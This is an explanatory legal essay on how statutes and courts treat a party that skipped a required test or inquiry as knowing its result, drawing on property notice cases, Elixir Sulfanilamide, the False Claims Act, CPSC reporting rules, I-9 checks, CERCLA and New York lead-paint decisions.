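# Statutory testing duties and constructive knowledge: when the law treats a party that skipped a required test as knowing the result

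## Actual knowledge, wilful blindness and constructive knowledge

Many legal rules depend on what a party knew. A seller who knew that its product was dangerous may face prosecution or heavier damages that a seller who did not know would avoid, which gives sellers a reason not to investigate. In some fields, legislatures have responded with a testing duty, which requires a party to carry out a test, inspection or evaluation even if nothing has made it suspicious. Some statutes also contain a deeming rule, under which a party that failed to inquire counts as knowing what the inquiry would have shown. The European Union's AI Act now imposes a testing duty on the developers of the most powerful AI models, who must evaluate them for dangers. Whether a developer that skips the evaluation can still plead ignorance depends on what "knowing" means in each rule that might apply, and lawyers use the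 word in several senses.

Suppose a firm checks the colour, shine and drying time of a wood varnish before launch, but doesn't test what the fumes do to a person who varnishes a floor with the windows shut. The fumes scar the lungs, and customers fall ill. The owner says truthfully that the firm did not know. This rules out only actual knowledge, which is one of the mental states that a legal rule might require.

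### The scale of mental states

The owner has denied actual knowledge. The firm would have it if the people running it were aware that the fumes are harmful, or were practically certain of it. *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (Alito, 2020) concerned a former Intel employee who had received e-mails and notices about the investment of his retirement savings. Pension law gave him three years to sue from the day he had "actual knowledge" of a breach. Records showed that he had visited the website holding the notices many times, but he testified that he did not remember reviewing them and had not known that his money was in hedge funds. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that a person does not necessarily know what is in a document that he received but did not read. By the same reasoning, an unopened toxicology report in the varnish chemist's inbox does not give the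 chemist actual knowledge, though it may help to prove it. Justice Alito added that a court can infer awareness from circumstantial evidence, so a drawer full of complaints about coughing could defeat the owner's denial.

Now suppose that the chemist has read enough about the solvent to think the fumes are very probably toxic, and cancels the laboratory booking so that there will never be a result. The chemist still lacks actual knowledge, but criminal courts treat this state of mind as equivalent to knowledge under the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), the Supreme Court of the United States held that the doctrine requires both a belief that the fact very probably exists and deliberate action to avoid learning of it. Many firms skip tests to save money. Their ignorance is deliberate in the everyday sense, but it is not wilful blindness unless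 they believe that the danger very probably exists.

A chemist is reckless if they think the fumes might be toxic, see that the risk is substantial, have no good reason for running it, and ship the varnish anyway. In a passage that Rantanen (2011) quotes, the *Global-Tech* court said that a reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, while a negligent one should have known of a similar risk but did not. Recklessness therefore requires awareness of the risk. A chemist who never considered that the fumes might be toxic is instead negligent if a reasonably careful chemist would have considered it.

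Constructive knowledge also rests on what a party should have known, so people confuse it with negligence. A negligent firm pays for the harm that its careless conduct caused. When a court finds constructive knowledge, it treats the firm as if it had known that the fumes scar lungs, and applies whatever consequence the relevant rule attaches to knowing. For example, if a statute stops sellers from relying on a disclaimer for defects they knew about, a firm with constructive knowledge of a defect loses its disclaimer, while a merely negligent firm keeps it. This assumes that the statute accepts constructive knowledge as knowledge, which is often the whole dispute. In the Intel case the word "actual" settled it, because Congress had expressly included both kinds of knowledge in other time limits of the same pension statute but not in the one at issue.

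A company has no mind of its own, so courts have to look at what its people know. Alito describes constructive knowledge as knowledge that the law will sometimes "impute", but it is clearer to keep "imputed" for cases where somebody in the company really does know, and "constructive" for cases where nobody does. If the varnish chemist is aware of the danger and tells nobody, a court can impute the chemist's knowledge to the company. Prosecutors have pushed imputation further with a "collective knowledge" doctrine, which aggregates what different employees know (Savage and McCrary, 2012, *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech*). One employee might know which solvent is in the tin, and another that customers use it in closed rooms. Even this doctrine can't supply the result of a test that nobody ran, because no employee knows any part of it.

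### The duty to inquire in property law

Courts developed constructive knowledge, under the name of constructive notice, in disputes over land and other property. A typical dispute is between two innocent parties, one who holds an earlier right over a house, such as an unrecorded mortgage, and one who has since paid the owner for the house. In equity, the buyer takes the house free of the earlier right if the buyer paid in good faith and without notice of it. Buyers could therefore benefit from asking no questions, so English judges treated a buyer who failed to ask as having notice of what the questions would have revealed.

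Vice-Chancellor Wigram's formula in *Jones v Smith* (1841), which the Indian law reporter AIR Online reproduces, sorts cases of constructive notice into two classes. In the first, the buyer actually knew that something affected the property, and the court treats him as also having notice of whatever an inquiry into it would have uncovered. In the second, the buyer deliberately avoided inquiry to escape notice, which comes close to wilful blindness. The lender in this case narrowly fell outside both classes. He was about to lend on the security of land when the owner and his wife mentioned a marriage settlement and assured him that it covered only the wife's property. He insisted on seeing it, but they told him that a relative had it and that asking for it would offend an elderly aunt from whom they hoped to inherit. The settlement did cover the land. Wigram held that the lender had no notice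 of this, because he had asked and the couple had put him off with a plausible story.

A wine merchant in another English case, *Whitbread v Boulnois*, had less information but fared worse. He took a mortgage from a London publican, knowing that the publican owed his brewer money and that London brewers commonly lent to publicans against a deposit of title deeds. He never asked the brewer, who did hold deeds, and the court gave the brewer's earlier claim priority.

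In *Williamson v Brown* (1857), the plaintiff had enough information to require him to look for an earlier, unrecorded mortgage. He searched diligently and did not find it. His opponent argued that the duty to inquire carried notice with it whatever the inquiry produced. The New York Court of Appeals disagreed and ordered a new trial. Suspicious facts raise a presumption that the buyer either learned the truth or negligently failed to, but the buyer can rebut it by proving that a proper search found nothing. Under this rule, a buyer who fails to inquire is treated as knowing only what a diligent inquiry would have revealed.

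Legislatures later wrote much the same structure into statutes. In the Oklahoma Statutes, *Circumstances putting one on inquiry deemed constructive notice* applies to a person with actual notice of circumstances that would make a prudent person inquire about a particular fact. A person who then fails to inquire with reasonable diligence is deemed to have constructive notice "of the fact itself". In England, section 199 of the *Law of Property Act 1925* limits the notice that can prejudice a purchaser to what the purchaser knew, or would have known after such inquiries and inspections "as ought reasonably to have been made". A separate paragraph adds what the purchaser's solicitor or other agent learned in the same transaction, or would have learned by reasonable inquiry. The section thus separates imputed knowledge from constructive knowledge but allows the two to combine.

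In *Camino Real Enters., Inc. v. Ortega* (1988), a couple named Ortega had bought a building lot in Las Cruces, New Mexico. Their title company found a recorded contract of sale but did not read all the attachments, one of which required lot owners to pay a share of the cost of improvements to the subdivision. Chief Justice Scarborough treated the Ortegas as knowing everything that a reasonably diligent inquiry would have revealed, so they had to pay their share.

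The duty to inquire ordinarily arises when a party actually knows a suspicious fact. Judges have disagreed about how suspicious the fact must be. In *Crédit Agricole Corporation and Investment Bank v Papadimitriou*, an appeal from Gibraltar to the Privy Council in London, Lord Clarke (2015) settled on a "serious possibility" that somebody else has a right to the property. A mere possibility is not enough, but the party need not see that wrongdoing is probable, since the purpose of inquiring is to find that out. Clarke also endorsed an earlier judge's remark that a bank's account officers "are not detectives" and may begin by assuming that their customers are honest.

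The facts of that appeal show that a party can have constructive notice without being wilfully blind. An art dealer sold a furniture collection that he had misappropriated. He then moved about $10.3 million of the proceeds through a Panamanian company and a Liechtenstein foundation into the bank's Gibraltar branch, where the deposit secured a loan from the London branch. The trial judge found that nobody at the bank had been dishonest or had turned a blind eye. The bank still lost, because a reasonable bank would have asked what commercial purpose such an expensive and roundabout arrangement served. The choice of question mattered because the trial judge, who had concentrated on where the money came from, concluded that asking about it would have revealed nothing useful. The appeal judges concentrated instead on the arrangement's commercial purpose, for which the only convincing explanation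 was money laundering.

Land is a partial exception to the need for suspicion. Careful buyers search the title whether or not anything looks odd, and New Mexico's recording statute makes a recorded document notice "to all the world". In *Manchester Trust v Furness* (1895), Lord Justice Lindley warned against extending constructive notice from land to commercial transactions. He said that title to land "can be leisurely investigated", whereas merchants have no time for it, and that the extension would mean "paralyzing the trade of the country". The Gibraltar case shows that modern judges do apply constructive notice to a bank's dealings, but they do so after something has given the bank reason to inquire, so much of Lindley's point still holds.

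### The party that suspects nothing

The varnish firm sells goods, and if nobody there has come across a worrying fact about the solvent, the duty to inquire never starts. Unless another rule requires the firm to investigate, a court will normally not treat it as knowing what the fumes do. The firm may well be negligent, but a rule that requires knowledge does not apply to it. This is somewhat perverse, because the firm is legally safer if its staff are less curious, since a curious chemist might come across a fact that triggers the duty.

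A case very close to the varnish case occurred in the United States in 1937. Sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, had a good safety record as a tablet and a powder. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, a history written for the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how the S.E. Massengill Company came to sell it as a liquid. Its chief chemist, Harold Cole Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Diethylene glycol is a poison that can cause kidney failure. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. The medical history *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the number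 at 105. Fewer than six of the 240 gallons the company had made caused these deaths, and officials recovered the rest.

Nobody at the company had tested for toxicity, and no law required them to. Ballentine writes that a few simple experiments on animals would have exposed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent was toxic. Under the property-law approach, a court probably could not have used those articles to impute knowledge to the company, because the party must first know a fact that should have led it to inquire, and Watkins had apparently not read them. The owner, Samuel Evans Massengill, said that he and his chemists could not have foreseen the results, and added: "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part."

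Federal officials seized the product 25 times for misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and the product contained none. Had the company called it a "solution", they would have had no charge to bring. Accounts of the case against Massengill differ on the charges. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* gives misbranding as the only charge and $26,000, the legal maximum, as the fine. EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* reports that the owner pleaded guilty to 174 counts of adulterating and misbranding. Neither account records a charge for failing to test, which was not an offence at the time. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, complained that the law had left the agency with a "technical and trivial" charge. Despite its ignorance, the company did pay more than half a million dollars in claims over the deaths.

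Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to prove that a new drug was safe before releasing it. The Act dealt with the gap without attributing any knowledge to the maker. A company that released a new drug without that proof broke the law, whatever its chemists knew or suspected.

### Choosing a point on the scale: the False Claims Act

When a legislature wants liability to depend on knowledge, it can decide which states of mind short of actual knowledge also count. Under the US False Claims Act, anyone who "knowingly" presents a false claim for government money owes a civil penalty plus three times the government's loss. Congress added a definition of "knowingly" in 1986, and the version in the U.S. Code (2010) covers a person who has actual knowledge of the information, or who acts in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of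 its truth or falsity. The government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud.

The Supreme Court of the United States considered the meaning of those phrases in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023). Two retail chains, SuperValu and Safeway, had for years run discount programmes for prescription drugs while reporting their higher retail prices to public health programmes as their "usual and customary" prices. A lower court ruled for the companies because a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" in a way that made the reports true. The justices unanimously rejected that approach and held that the test is what the defendant itself believed when it submitted the claim. They read deliberate ignorance as being aware of a substantial risk that the statement is false and intentionally avoiding the steps that would confirm it. They read reckless disregard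 as being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submitting it anyway.

"Deliberate ignorance" in this Act is easier to prove than wilful blindness, because awareness of a substantial risk is enough, while *Global-Tech* requires belief in a high probability. Congress still set the standard above negligence. In *USA v. C.W. Roen Construction* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that mere negligence and innocent mistakes do not make a party liable under the Act.

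Suppose the varnish firm sells to the navy and certifies that its product is safe to use indoors. If the chemist suspected that the fumes were harmful and avoided the test for that reason, the certificate is knowingly false. If it never occurred to anyone that the fumes might be harmful, the certificate is false but, on the Supreme Court's description, not knowingly so. If the navy's contract requires a fume test and the firm certifies that it carried one out, however, the certificate is knowingly false even if the firm has no idea what the test would have shown, because its staff know that they never ran it.

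## How statutes attribute knowledge to a party that did not inquire

A firm that falsely certifies a fume test knows that it skipped the test. Many legal rules depend on a different piece of knowledge, namely that the fumes scar lungs, and the firm still lacks that. To get from the skipped test to knowledge of the danger, a claimant or regulator needs an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

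1. A statute required the party to make a particular inquiry.
2. The party did not make it.
3. A proper inquiry would have shown fact F.
4. A legal rule attributes F to a party that failed to make the inquiry.
5. The law therefore treats the party as knowing F, for the purpose that the rule covers.

Suppose a legislature responds to the varnish injuries by requiring every maker to test its varnish's fumes before sale and fining any that does not. The varnish firm skips the test. The regulator needs only the first two premises to collect the fine. An injured customer may need the whole argument, for example when relying on a statute that bars sellers from disclaiming liability for defects they knew about.

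The new law establishes the first premise for this customer, even though nobody at the firm suspected anything. The firm's records will usually prove the second. The third requires evidence, which can be hard to find because there is no test result. The fourth is a question of law, and the duty to test does not establish it. A legislature can require a test and punish firms that skip it without changing what the law treats anyone as knowing.

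There is a reasonable argument for reading every testing duty to mean that a party that skips the test is treated as knowing the result. The duty exists to make firms find things out, so a firm that escapes liability because it didn't test benefits from its own breach. The English judges who created constructive notice reasoned similarly. But a legislature that sets a fine for skipping a test has already chosen a consequence, and the consequences of knowing are often far heavier. Legislatures can also write this rule into a statute when they want it. A court that doesn't find it there will therefore want an established doctrine that supports treating the party as knowing.

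Statutes apply one of three kinds of rule to a party that did not inquire. A deeming rule requires the decision-maker to treat the party as knowing what the inquiry would have shown. A permitted inference allows the decision-maker to do so but does not require it. The third kind of rule does not attribute knowledge to the party, but prevents it from using ignorance as a defence.

### Deeming rules: hazardous consumer products

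Under the US Consumer Product Safety Act, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report a dangerous product to the government immediately. The duty begins when the firm obtains information that reasonably points to a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or to an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A firm might hope to avoid the duty by not obtaining such information.

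Under the regulations of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which receives these reports, a firm cannot avoid knowledge by failing to inquire. The section headed "Imputed knowledge" (16 CFR 1115.11) first treats a firm as having information once it reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance. It then extends to information that no one at the firm has received. The Commission "will deem a subject firm to know" what a reasonable person in its circumstances would know, including what the firm would have learned by taking due care to find out whether complaints were true, or by investigating a death or serious injury reasonably quickly.

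Suppose three customers write to the varnish firm in March. Two coughed for days after varnishing a floor, and the third spent weeks in hospital. A clerk files the letters with the refund requests, and nobody investigates. The complaints called for an investigation, so the first premise holds, although the requirement to investigate comes from the complaints and the regulation together, not from a separate testing duty. A prompt investigation would have included a call to the hospital and probably a fume test, which would have exposed the danger. The regulation therefore attributes knowledge of the danger to the firm, and the Commission can treat the firm as having known in the spring that it had something to report.

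The date from which a firm is treated as knowing matters as much as whether it is treated as knowing, because the offence is reporting late or not at all. A companion provision, section 1115.14, ordinarily gives the firm ten working days to investigate. After that, the Commission deems the firm to have received and considered everything a diligent investigation would have found.

The regulations go further for deaths and grievous bodily injuries. A firm must report information that its product may have caused one unless it "has investigated and determined that the information is not reportable". A firm that ignores the hospital letter is therefore in breach even if an investigation would have shown that there was nothing to report.

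The law is less clear when a firm skips a test before any complaint arrives. The Act also requires testing; a maker of children's products, for instance, must have samples tested by an outside laboratory that the Commission accepts. The deeming rule does not mention skipped tests, but its general standard is what a reasonable person in the firm's circumstances would know, and a toy maker's circumstances include a legal duty to test. The toy maker would have difficulty arguing that a reasonable firm would have broken the law and stayed ignorant. The Commission also expects firms to study quality-control data, laboratory reports, and any information about a product's performance abroad that they reasonably should have obtained. The rule therefore probably covers the result of a legally required test that a firm skipped, but this is an interpretation of its general wording.

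The regulation is also weak because, by its own terms, it gives the Commission's interpretation of the reporting duty, and a court could interpret the duty differently. For civil penalties, Congress removed most of this doubt by putting a similar rule in the Act itself. A firm that "knowingly" fails to report owes up to $100,000 for each violation and up to $15 million for a related series, before adjustment for inflation. Section 20 defines "knowingly" to include both actual knowledge and "the presumed having of knowledge" that a reasonable person would have in the circumstances, including what due care would reveal about the truth of representations. The Act's criminal penalties use different wording.

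For civil penalties, then, a firm that was merely careless can act "knowingly", which it could not do under the False Claims Act.

The deemed knowledge also has a limited use, because the regulation applies when the Commission is "evaluating whether or when a subject firm should have reported". It does not establish that the varnish firm committed fraud, and a customer who sues over a disclaimer can't simply rely on it to prove what the firm knew. The Commission allows a firm to deny in its report that its product is defective, and the Commission's explanation of "defect" is not intended to apply in any other area of law.

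### Permitted inferences: the I-9 form

The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 requires US employers to check that each person they hire is allowed to work in the country. Within three business days, the employer must examine documents from an official list, such as a US passport, or a driver's licence together with a social security card, and record them on Form I-9. If the worker's permission has an expiry date, the employer must check again by that date. An employer that skips these steps commits what officials call a paperwork violation. Employing someone while "knowing" that the person is unauthorised is a separate violation with heavier penalties.

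An employer could try to avoid the second violation by committing the first. The definition of "knowing" in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employer Requirements* (8 CFR 274a.1) connects the two. It covers actual knowledge and also knowledge that one may fairly infer from facts that would lead a reasonably careful person to find out. Under this definition, constructive knowledge "may include" situations where the employer fails to complete the I-9 or completes it improperly, has information indicating that the worker is unauthorised, or acts with reckless and wanton disregard for the consequences of letting somebody else bring unauthorised workers into its workforce.

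Because the rule uses the word "may," a judge who finds a blank I-9 can infer knowledge but does not have to, whereas a deeming rule would require the inference. In practice, judges have looked for more than the blank form, usually a warning about a particular worker.

The Ninth Circuit accepted constructive knowledge in *Mester Manufacturing Co. v. INS* (1989), before the regulations defined it. Immigration officials had found through a computer search that a worker's green card was false, and the employer responded inadequately to what they told it. The court held that the employer had constructive knowledge even if none of its staff specifically knew that the worker was unauthorised. It took this reasoning from criminal cases on wilful blindness.

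In *New El Rey Sausage Co. v. INS* (1991), immigration officials wrote to a sausage maker identifying the workers they considered unauthorised and explaining why. The company asked the workers whether their cards were valid, and they said yes. The same court held that this was not enough to avoid being treated as knowing they were unauthorised. It reasoned that an employer who learns that a worker's documents are invalid is in the same position as if the worker had never produced any.

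In *Collins Foods International v. INS* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected a knowing-hire charge against an employer that had examined documents that reasonably appeared genuine. It held that the employer had no obligation to establish whether they really were. The court also warned against applying constructive knowledge freely in this field, because employers who fear being held to know too much may start turning away people who look or sound foreign. The regulation reflects the same concern. It bars inferring knowledge from a worker's "foreign appearance or accent", and its definition of knowledge does not permit employers to demand extra documents.

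After these three decisions, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit followed the *Mester* and *New El Rey* approach in *Split Rail Fence Co. v. United States* (2017). Split Rail, a Colorado fencing company, received a notice in 2009 that 32 of its current workers appeared to be unauthorised. The company gave them the notice and filmed their responses. It dismissed the 23 who would not affirm that they were allowed to work. The other nine affirmed that they were and kept their jobs. Two years later, a second notice listed the same nine workers.

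The company's owner replied that he had no reason to doubt the workers. They had bank accounts, cars, homes and mortgages, and many had brought their families to company picnics. The Tenth Circuit considered this irrelevant because none of it is on the official list of documents. It held that a specific warning and a failure to recheck the workers as the statute requires are enough to establish constructive knowledge unless the employer rebuts it. An employer can rebut it by showing that the warning was inadequate or that it did examine fresh documents from the list, but Split Rail could show neither.

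The opinion is also a useful test of the missing-form rule because it deals with a skipped check. Split Rail had hired Jaime Lopez Ramirez based on a passport stamp that allowed him to work until 13 September 2010, and it kept a photocopy of the stamp. He went on working after that date, and the company left the re-verification section of his I-9 blank. The government charged this only as a paperwork violation, and the court upheld the charge. The finding of constructive knowledge concerned the nine workers in the notices and was based on those notices.

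A Justice Department tribunal considered a larger set of incomplete forms in *United States of America v. El Paso Paper Box, Inc* (2022). When the inspectors gave notice, the company had no I-9 on file for two workers and defective ones for dozens more. The employer's section was blank on ten forms and contained only the business's name and address on another 28. The government nevertheless charged the company with knowledge in the case of only one worker.

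That worker had presented a permit that expired on 30 November 2017, and the company had copied the date onto the I-9. Nobody checked again, and for 19 days in December the worker had no authorisation. The company conceded the gap but denied knowing about it. The judge, Jean King, held that it had constructive knowledge because it had written down the expiry date. She quoted the regulation's other two examples of constructive knowledge and left out the one about incomplete forms.

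This case contains all five steps of the argument. The regulations required a second check by 30 November, and the company did not make it. A check would have shown that the worker had no current permission, as the company admitted. The definition of "knowing" allowed the judge to attribute that fact to the company, and she did so only to find a civil violation. But the date on the form persuaded her. The company had the relevant information in its own files, which brings the case close to the older duty to inquire.

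A missing form was not enough on its own to establish constructive knowledge in any of these cases, though the wording of the regulation would let a judge find that it was. The *El Paso* decision is only weak evidence against such a finding, because the government did not ask for one and many of the workers with blank forms may have been entitled to work.

The third premise gives judges good reason to be cautious, though. Most people whose employer neglects the paperwork are authorised, so a blank form alone is weak evidence that any one of them is not. Even if the worker is unauthorised, a proper check might not have revealed it, because the employer may accept a forgery that looks genuine. A skipped check is therefore a poor basis for concluding that the employer would have learned the truth. A specific warning or a recorded expiry date solves this problem because it shows what the employer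 would have found.

### Lost defences: contaminated land

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, known as CERCLA or Superfund, makes the current owner of contaminated land liable for cleaning it up. The government does not have to prove that the owner knew about the contamination. An owner who neither caused it nor knew about it is still liable unless a defence applies.

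An innocent buyer has a defence if it proves, among other things, that it did not know and "had no reason to know" of the contamination when it acquired the land. To show that it had no reason to know, the buyer must have made "all appropriate inquiries" into the property's previous ownership and uses before buying. For a commercial site, the Environmental Protection Agency's rules require an environmental professional to interview past and present owners and occupants, search government and historical records, and inspect the property. The main parts of this work must be done within the 180 days before the purchase. A home buyer can satisfy the requirement with an inspection and a title search if these reveal no reason to look further.

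Suppose the varnish firm buys a plot for a new warehouse and, to save money, skips the inquiry. An old city directory would have shown that a dry cleaner once stood there. Two years later the authorities find cleaning solvent in the groundwater. The firm truthfully says it did not know. The authorities don't have to prove otherwise, because the innocent-buyer defence requires the firm to prove that it made appropriate inquiries, which it cannot do.

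The effect is close to that of a deeming rule, but the argument is shorter. The statute's wording makes the inquiry itself a condition of the defence, so the third premise, that an inquiry would have revealed the fact, is unnecessary. Even if the varnish firm showed that the directory had been lost, that the dry cleaner had left no trace in any other record, and that the best consultant in the state would have found nothing, it would have no defence. CERCLA is stricter in this respect than the rule in *Williamson v Brown*, the New York mortgage case, and the court does not have to decide what an inquiry would have found.

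It is also milder because no one has to inquire. A person may buy an industrial site without asking any questions and won't be fined for it. The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, because the statute requires inquiry only from those who want the defence. A buyer who is confident that the land is clean, or rich enough to take the risk, can skip the inquiry.

Such a defence could discourage buyers from looking closely, since a buyer who finds contamination can no longer claim innocence. Congress addressed this in 2002 by adding protection for buyers who know that the land is contaminated. They too must make all appropriate inquiries before the purchase, and afterwards they must take reasonable steps to deal with the contamination. Finding contamination therefore no longer rules out protection, but a buyer who does not inquire can use neither defence.

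### Lead paint in New York, with and without a statute

Two decisions of the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, show how much difference a statute can make when the danger is the same. Old paint often contains lead, which damages the brains of young children who swallow the chips and dust. Lead in paint is invisible, so a landlord can easily be unaware of it. In both cases the landlord was liable only if it had notice of the hazard, and a family argued that it had constructive notice.

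*Juarez v. Wavecrest Mgt Team* (1996), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, concerned lead paint in a Bronx apartment building. New York City had banned lead paint indoors in 1960, and the city's Local Law 1 of 1982 required owners of apartment buildings to remove or cover it wherever a child aged six or under lived. In 1987, Noemi Juarez and her two small daughters sublet a room from a tenant, although the lease forbade subletting. Paint was falling from the ceiling, and Juarez found the girls eating it. Peggy, aged two, was diagnosed with lead poisoning. A city inspector found lead in 38 of 39 paint samples.

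The family argued that the law required landlords to inspect for lead even without any notice. The intermediate appeal court agreed, but the Court of Appeals did not. It presumed that the City Council knew the ordinary rule that a landlord must have notice of a defect, and that the Council had changed this rule only as far as the law clearly showed. The hazard under Local Law 1 consisted of both the lead and the child, and the landlord needed actual or constructive notice of each.

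The judges compared Local Law 1, the lead law, with the city's window-guard rules, which required landlords to send every household a yearly notice asking about children aged ten or under. If a tenant did not answer, the landlord had to visit and find out. The lead law contained nothing similar, so the judges concluded that a landlord had no duty to discover whether young children lived in its building. The first premise therefore fails, because a landlord that did not ask about children had not skipped a required inquiry.

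If the landlord knew that a young child lived in the apartment, it had constructive notice of any lead hazard there. Local Law 1 contained no rule deeming landlords to have this notice, and it did not expressly require them to test for lead. The court reached this result in two steps. First, because the law required landlords to deal with lead where young children lived, it gave them authority to enter those apartments to inspect and repair. Second, under an established judge-made doctrine of landlord and tenant law, an owner has constructive notice of defects in any part of a building that it has authority to enter.

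The law also made the missing test result easier to establish by presuming that, in a building from before 1960, peeling paint in a young child's apartment contained more lead than was allowed. The landlord in *Juarez* did not dispute that the paint had been peeling badly for a long time, so the only remaining question was whether it had notice that a young child lived there. Juarez had never told the landlord about the child, but she said that the building superintendent had watched the family move in. The landlord denied this, and the court sent the issue back for trial. Even with notice, the landlord could have avoided liability by showing that it had made reasonable efforts to deal with the lead, but it had made none.

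Later courts applied the rule in two steps, moving from an owner's notice of a child to constructive notice of the lead. In *Fritzberg v Albert* (2008), the parties did not dispute on appeal whether the owners knew of the child, so the New York appeal court could go straight to the second step. Cases are harder when the owner's notice of the child is disputed. *The Owner of a Cooperative Building Was Properly Found Liable for Failing* (New York Appellate Digest, 2024) describes a ruling about a mother who had sublet a cooperative apartment. The building's agents had dealt with her and her young daughter so often that the owner had constructive notice of the girl's presence, and was therefore liable for failing to remove the lead.

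The *Juarez* rule gave landlords a reason not to learn whether children lived in their apartments. The city's 2004 replacement law required them to ask every year, as the window-guard rules already did. A later measure, Local Law 31, adds a duty to test. According to *Left in the Dust* (2024), a tenants' advocacy report by the Cooper Square Committee, it requires a lead test in every pre-1960 dwelling starting in August 2025, whether or not a child lives there.

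The New York Court of Appeals also decided *Chapman v. Silber* (2001), which arose in Albany, where no such law governed the landlords' duties. James and Sallie Chapman moved into an upstairs apartment in 1994 with three children, including one-year-old Jaquan. The landlords kept a right to enter and made repairs. In the spring of 1995, Sallie Chapman told one of the landlords that large chunks of paint were coming off the porch. After a second complaint, he paid her husband $300 to repaint it. That August, Jaquan was hospitalized with a very high level of lead in his blood.

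Without a statute, the court held that a family can take its case to trial by showing five things about the landlord:

- It kept a right to enter the apartment and took on a duty to make repairs.
- It knew that the building dated from before the ban on lead paint indoors.
- It was aware that paint was peeling.
- It knew that lead paint is dangerous to young children.
- It knew that a young child lived in the apartment.

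The Chapmans had evidence on each of these points, so their claim could proceed. One of the four owners said he was unaware of the dangers of lead, but others admitted they knew. In the same opinion, the court upheld the dismissal of Carlisa Stover's claim in a second Albany case because she could not raise a triable question about her landlord's notice. She had complained about a door and a toilet, which her landlord repaired, but never about paint. Her son had been picking material out of holes in a stairway wall and eating it.

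Four of the five items concern what the landlord actually knew. A landlord who knew these facts had reason to suspect lead, much like the buyers in the property cases who had a duty to inquire. But the court refused to require every owner of an old house to test for lead. In *Taggart v Fandel* (2017), excerpted in the New York Appellate Digest, a later court quoted *Chapman* as declining to create such a duty from "general knowledge of the dangers" of lead paint in older homes. According to the opinion in *A. L. v. New York City Housing Authority*, published on FindLaw, New York State likewise has no blanket requirement for landlords to test. The state relies instead on doctors, who must test young children's blood.

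*Chapman* was still a victory for tenants. Before it, according to the New York news magazine City Limits, appeal courts outside the city dismissed a case unless the tenant had formally told the landlord that the apartment contained lead paint. But *Chapman* required more than *Juarez* did. Under *Juarez*, a city landlord who knew of the child had constructive notice of the lead, even if it had never noticed the paint or heard that lead was harmful. An Albany landlord also had to know about the peeling paint and the danger. Even then, the five items only get a family's claim to trial, whereas under *Juarez* knowledge of the child establishes notice.

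Both rules can apply within the same city, because Local Law 1 covers only some buildings. *C.T. v Ezra* (Supreme Court, Kings County, the trial court for Brooklyn, 2024) concerned a brownstone from about 1898. The owner, Karen Ezra, lived in part of the building, and both sides accepted that the *Chapman* test applied. City inspectors found hazardous lead paint in 30 places. Ezra had signed a form warning that lead is especially harmful to children, and she knew the tenants had a new baby because she had given the baby a present. Under the *Juarez* rule, knowing about the baby would have been enough to give her notice of the lead.

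Here the family also had to show that Ezra knew of peeling paint. She visited the common areas once or twice a month and testified that she saw only nicks from furniture. The photographs were too unclear to prove otherwise, so Justice Aaron Maslow refused to decide the issue without a trial. New York landlords have a common-law duty to take reasonable care of hallways and stairs, and the law generally treats them as knowing what a reasonable inspection would have found. A jury that believed Ezra never saw the peeling paint could therefore still find that she should have looked for it.

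## Negligence per se: liability for skipping the test without attributed knowledge

If the varnish fumes have scarred a customer's lungs, the customer can sue on much the same basis as the family in Karen Ezra's brownstone. In an ordinary negligence claim, the customer must prove that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury, but need not prove that the firm knew of the danger.

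Without a statute, the customer has to persuade a jury that a reasonably careful maker would have tested the fumes. The firm can answer that the test is expensive, that competitors don't run it and that nobody had complained. A statutory testing duty usually settles this dispute in the customer's favour because most US states follow the rule of negligence per se, which treats an unexcused breach of a safety statute as a failure of reasonable care.

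### What the claimant must show

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of US case law that courts often follow. Section 14 of its *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) treats a person as negligent who, without excuse, violates a statute "designed to protect against the type of accident the actor's conduct causes". The victim must also be among the people the statute protects. According to CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a chapter of an open casebook, the usual justification is that the legislature has already specified the right standard of care and the court borrows it.

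A speed limit is the simplest example. In *Talley v. Danek Medical, Inc*, a federal appeals decision applying Virginia law, Niemeyer (1999) imagines a driver who hits a pedestrian at 40 miles per hour where the limit is 35. The driver can't offer evidence that 40 was a reasonable speed on that road. If the doctrine applies, the varnish firm likewise can't offer evidence that a sensible maker would have skipped the test to save money.

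The claim can still fail on any of its elements. The plaintiff must show a violation, which is easier if the statute is specific. Arizona courts apply the doctrine only to statutes that require or forbid particular acts, according to a survey of the states by Bexis, a lawyer who defends drug and device makers. A law that requires a 48-hour inhalation test before sale would qualify. A law that requires makers to assess their products adequately probably would not, because the jury would still have to decide what was adequate, as in an ordinary negligence case.

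The injury must also be of the type the statute was meant to prevent. In the English case of *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored a rule that required pens for the sheep on board, and a storm washed the sheep into the sea. Their owner lost the case because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading among the animals. If the legislature required fume tests only because varnish vapour can catch fire, a customer with scarred lungs would have the same difficulty. If it required them only to protect workers in varnish factories, a customer at home would be outside the protected class.

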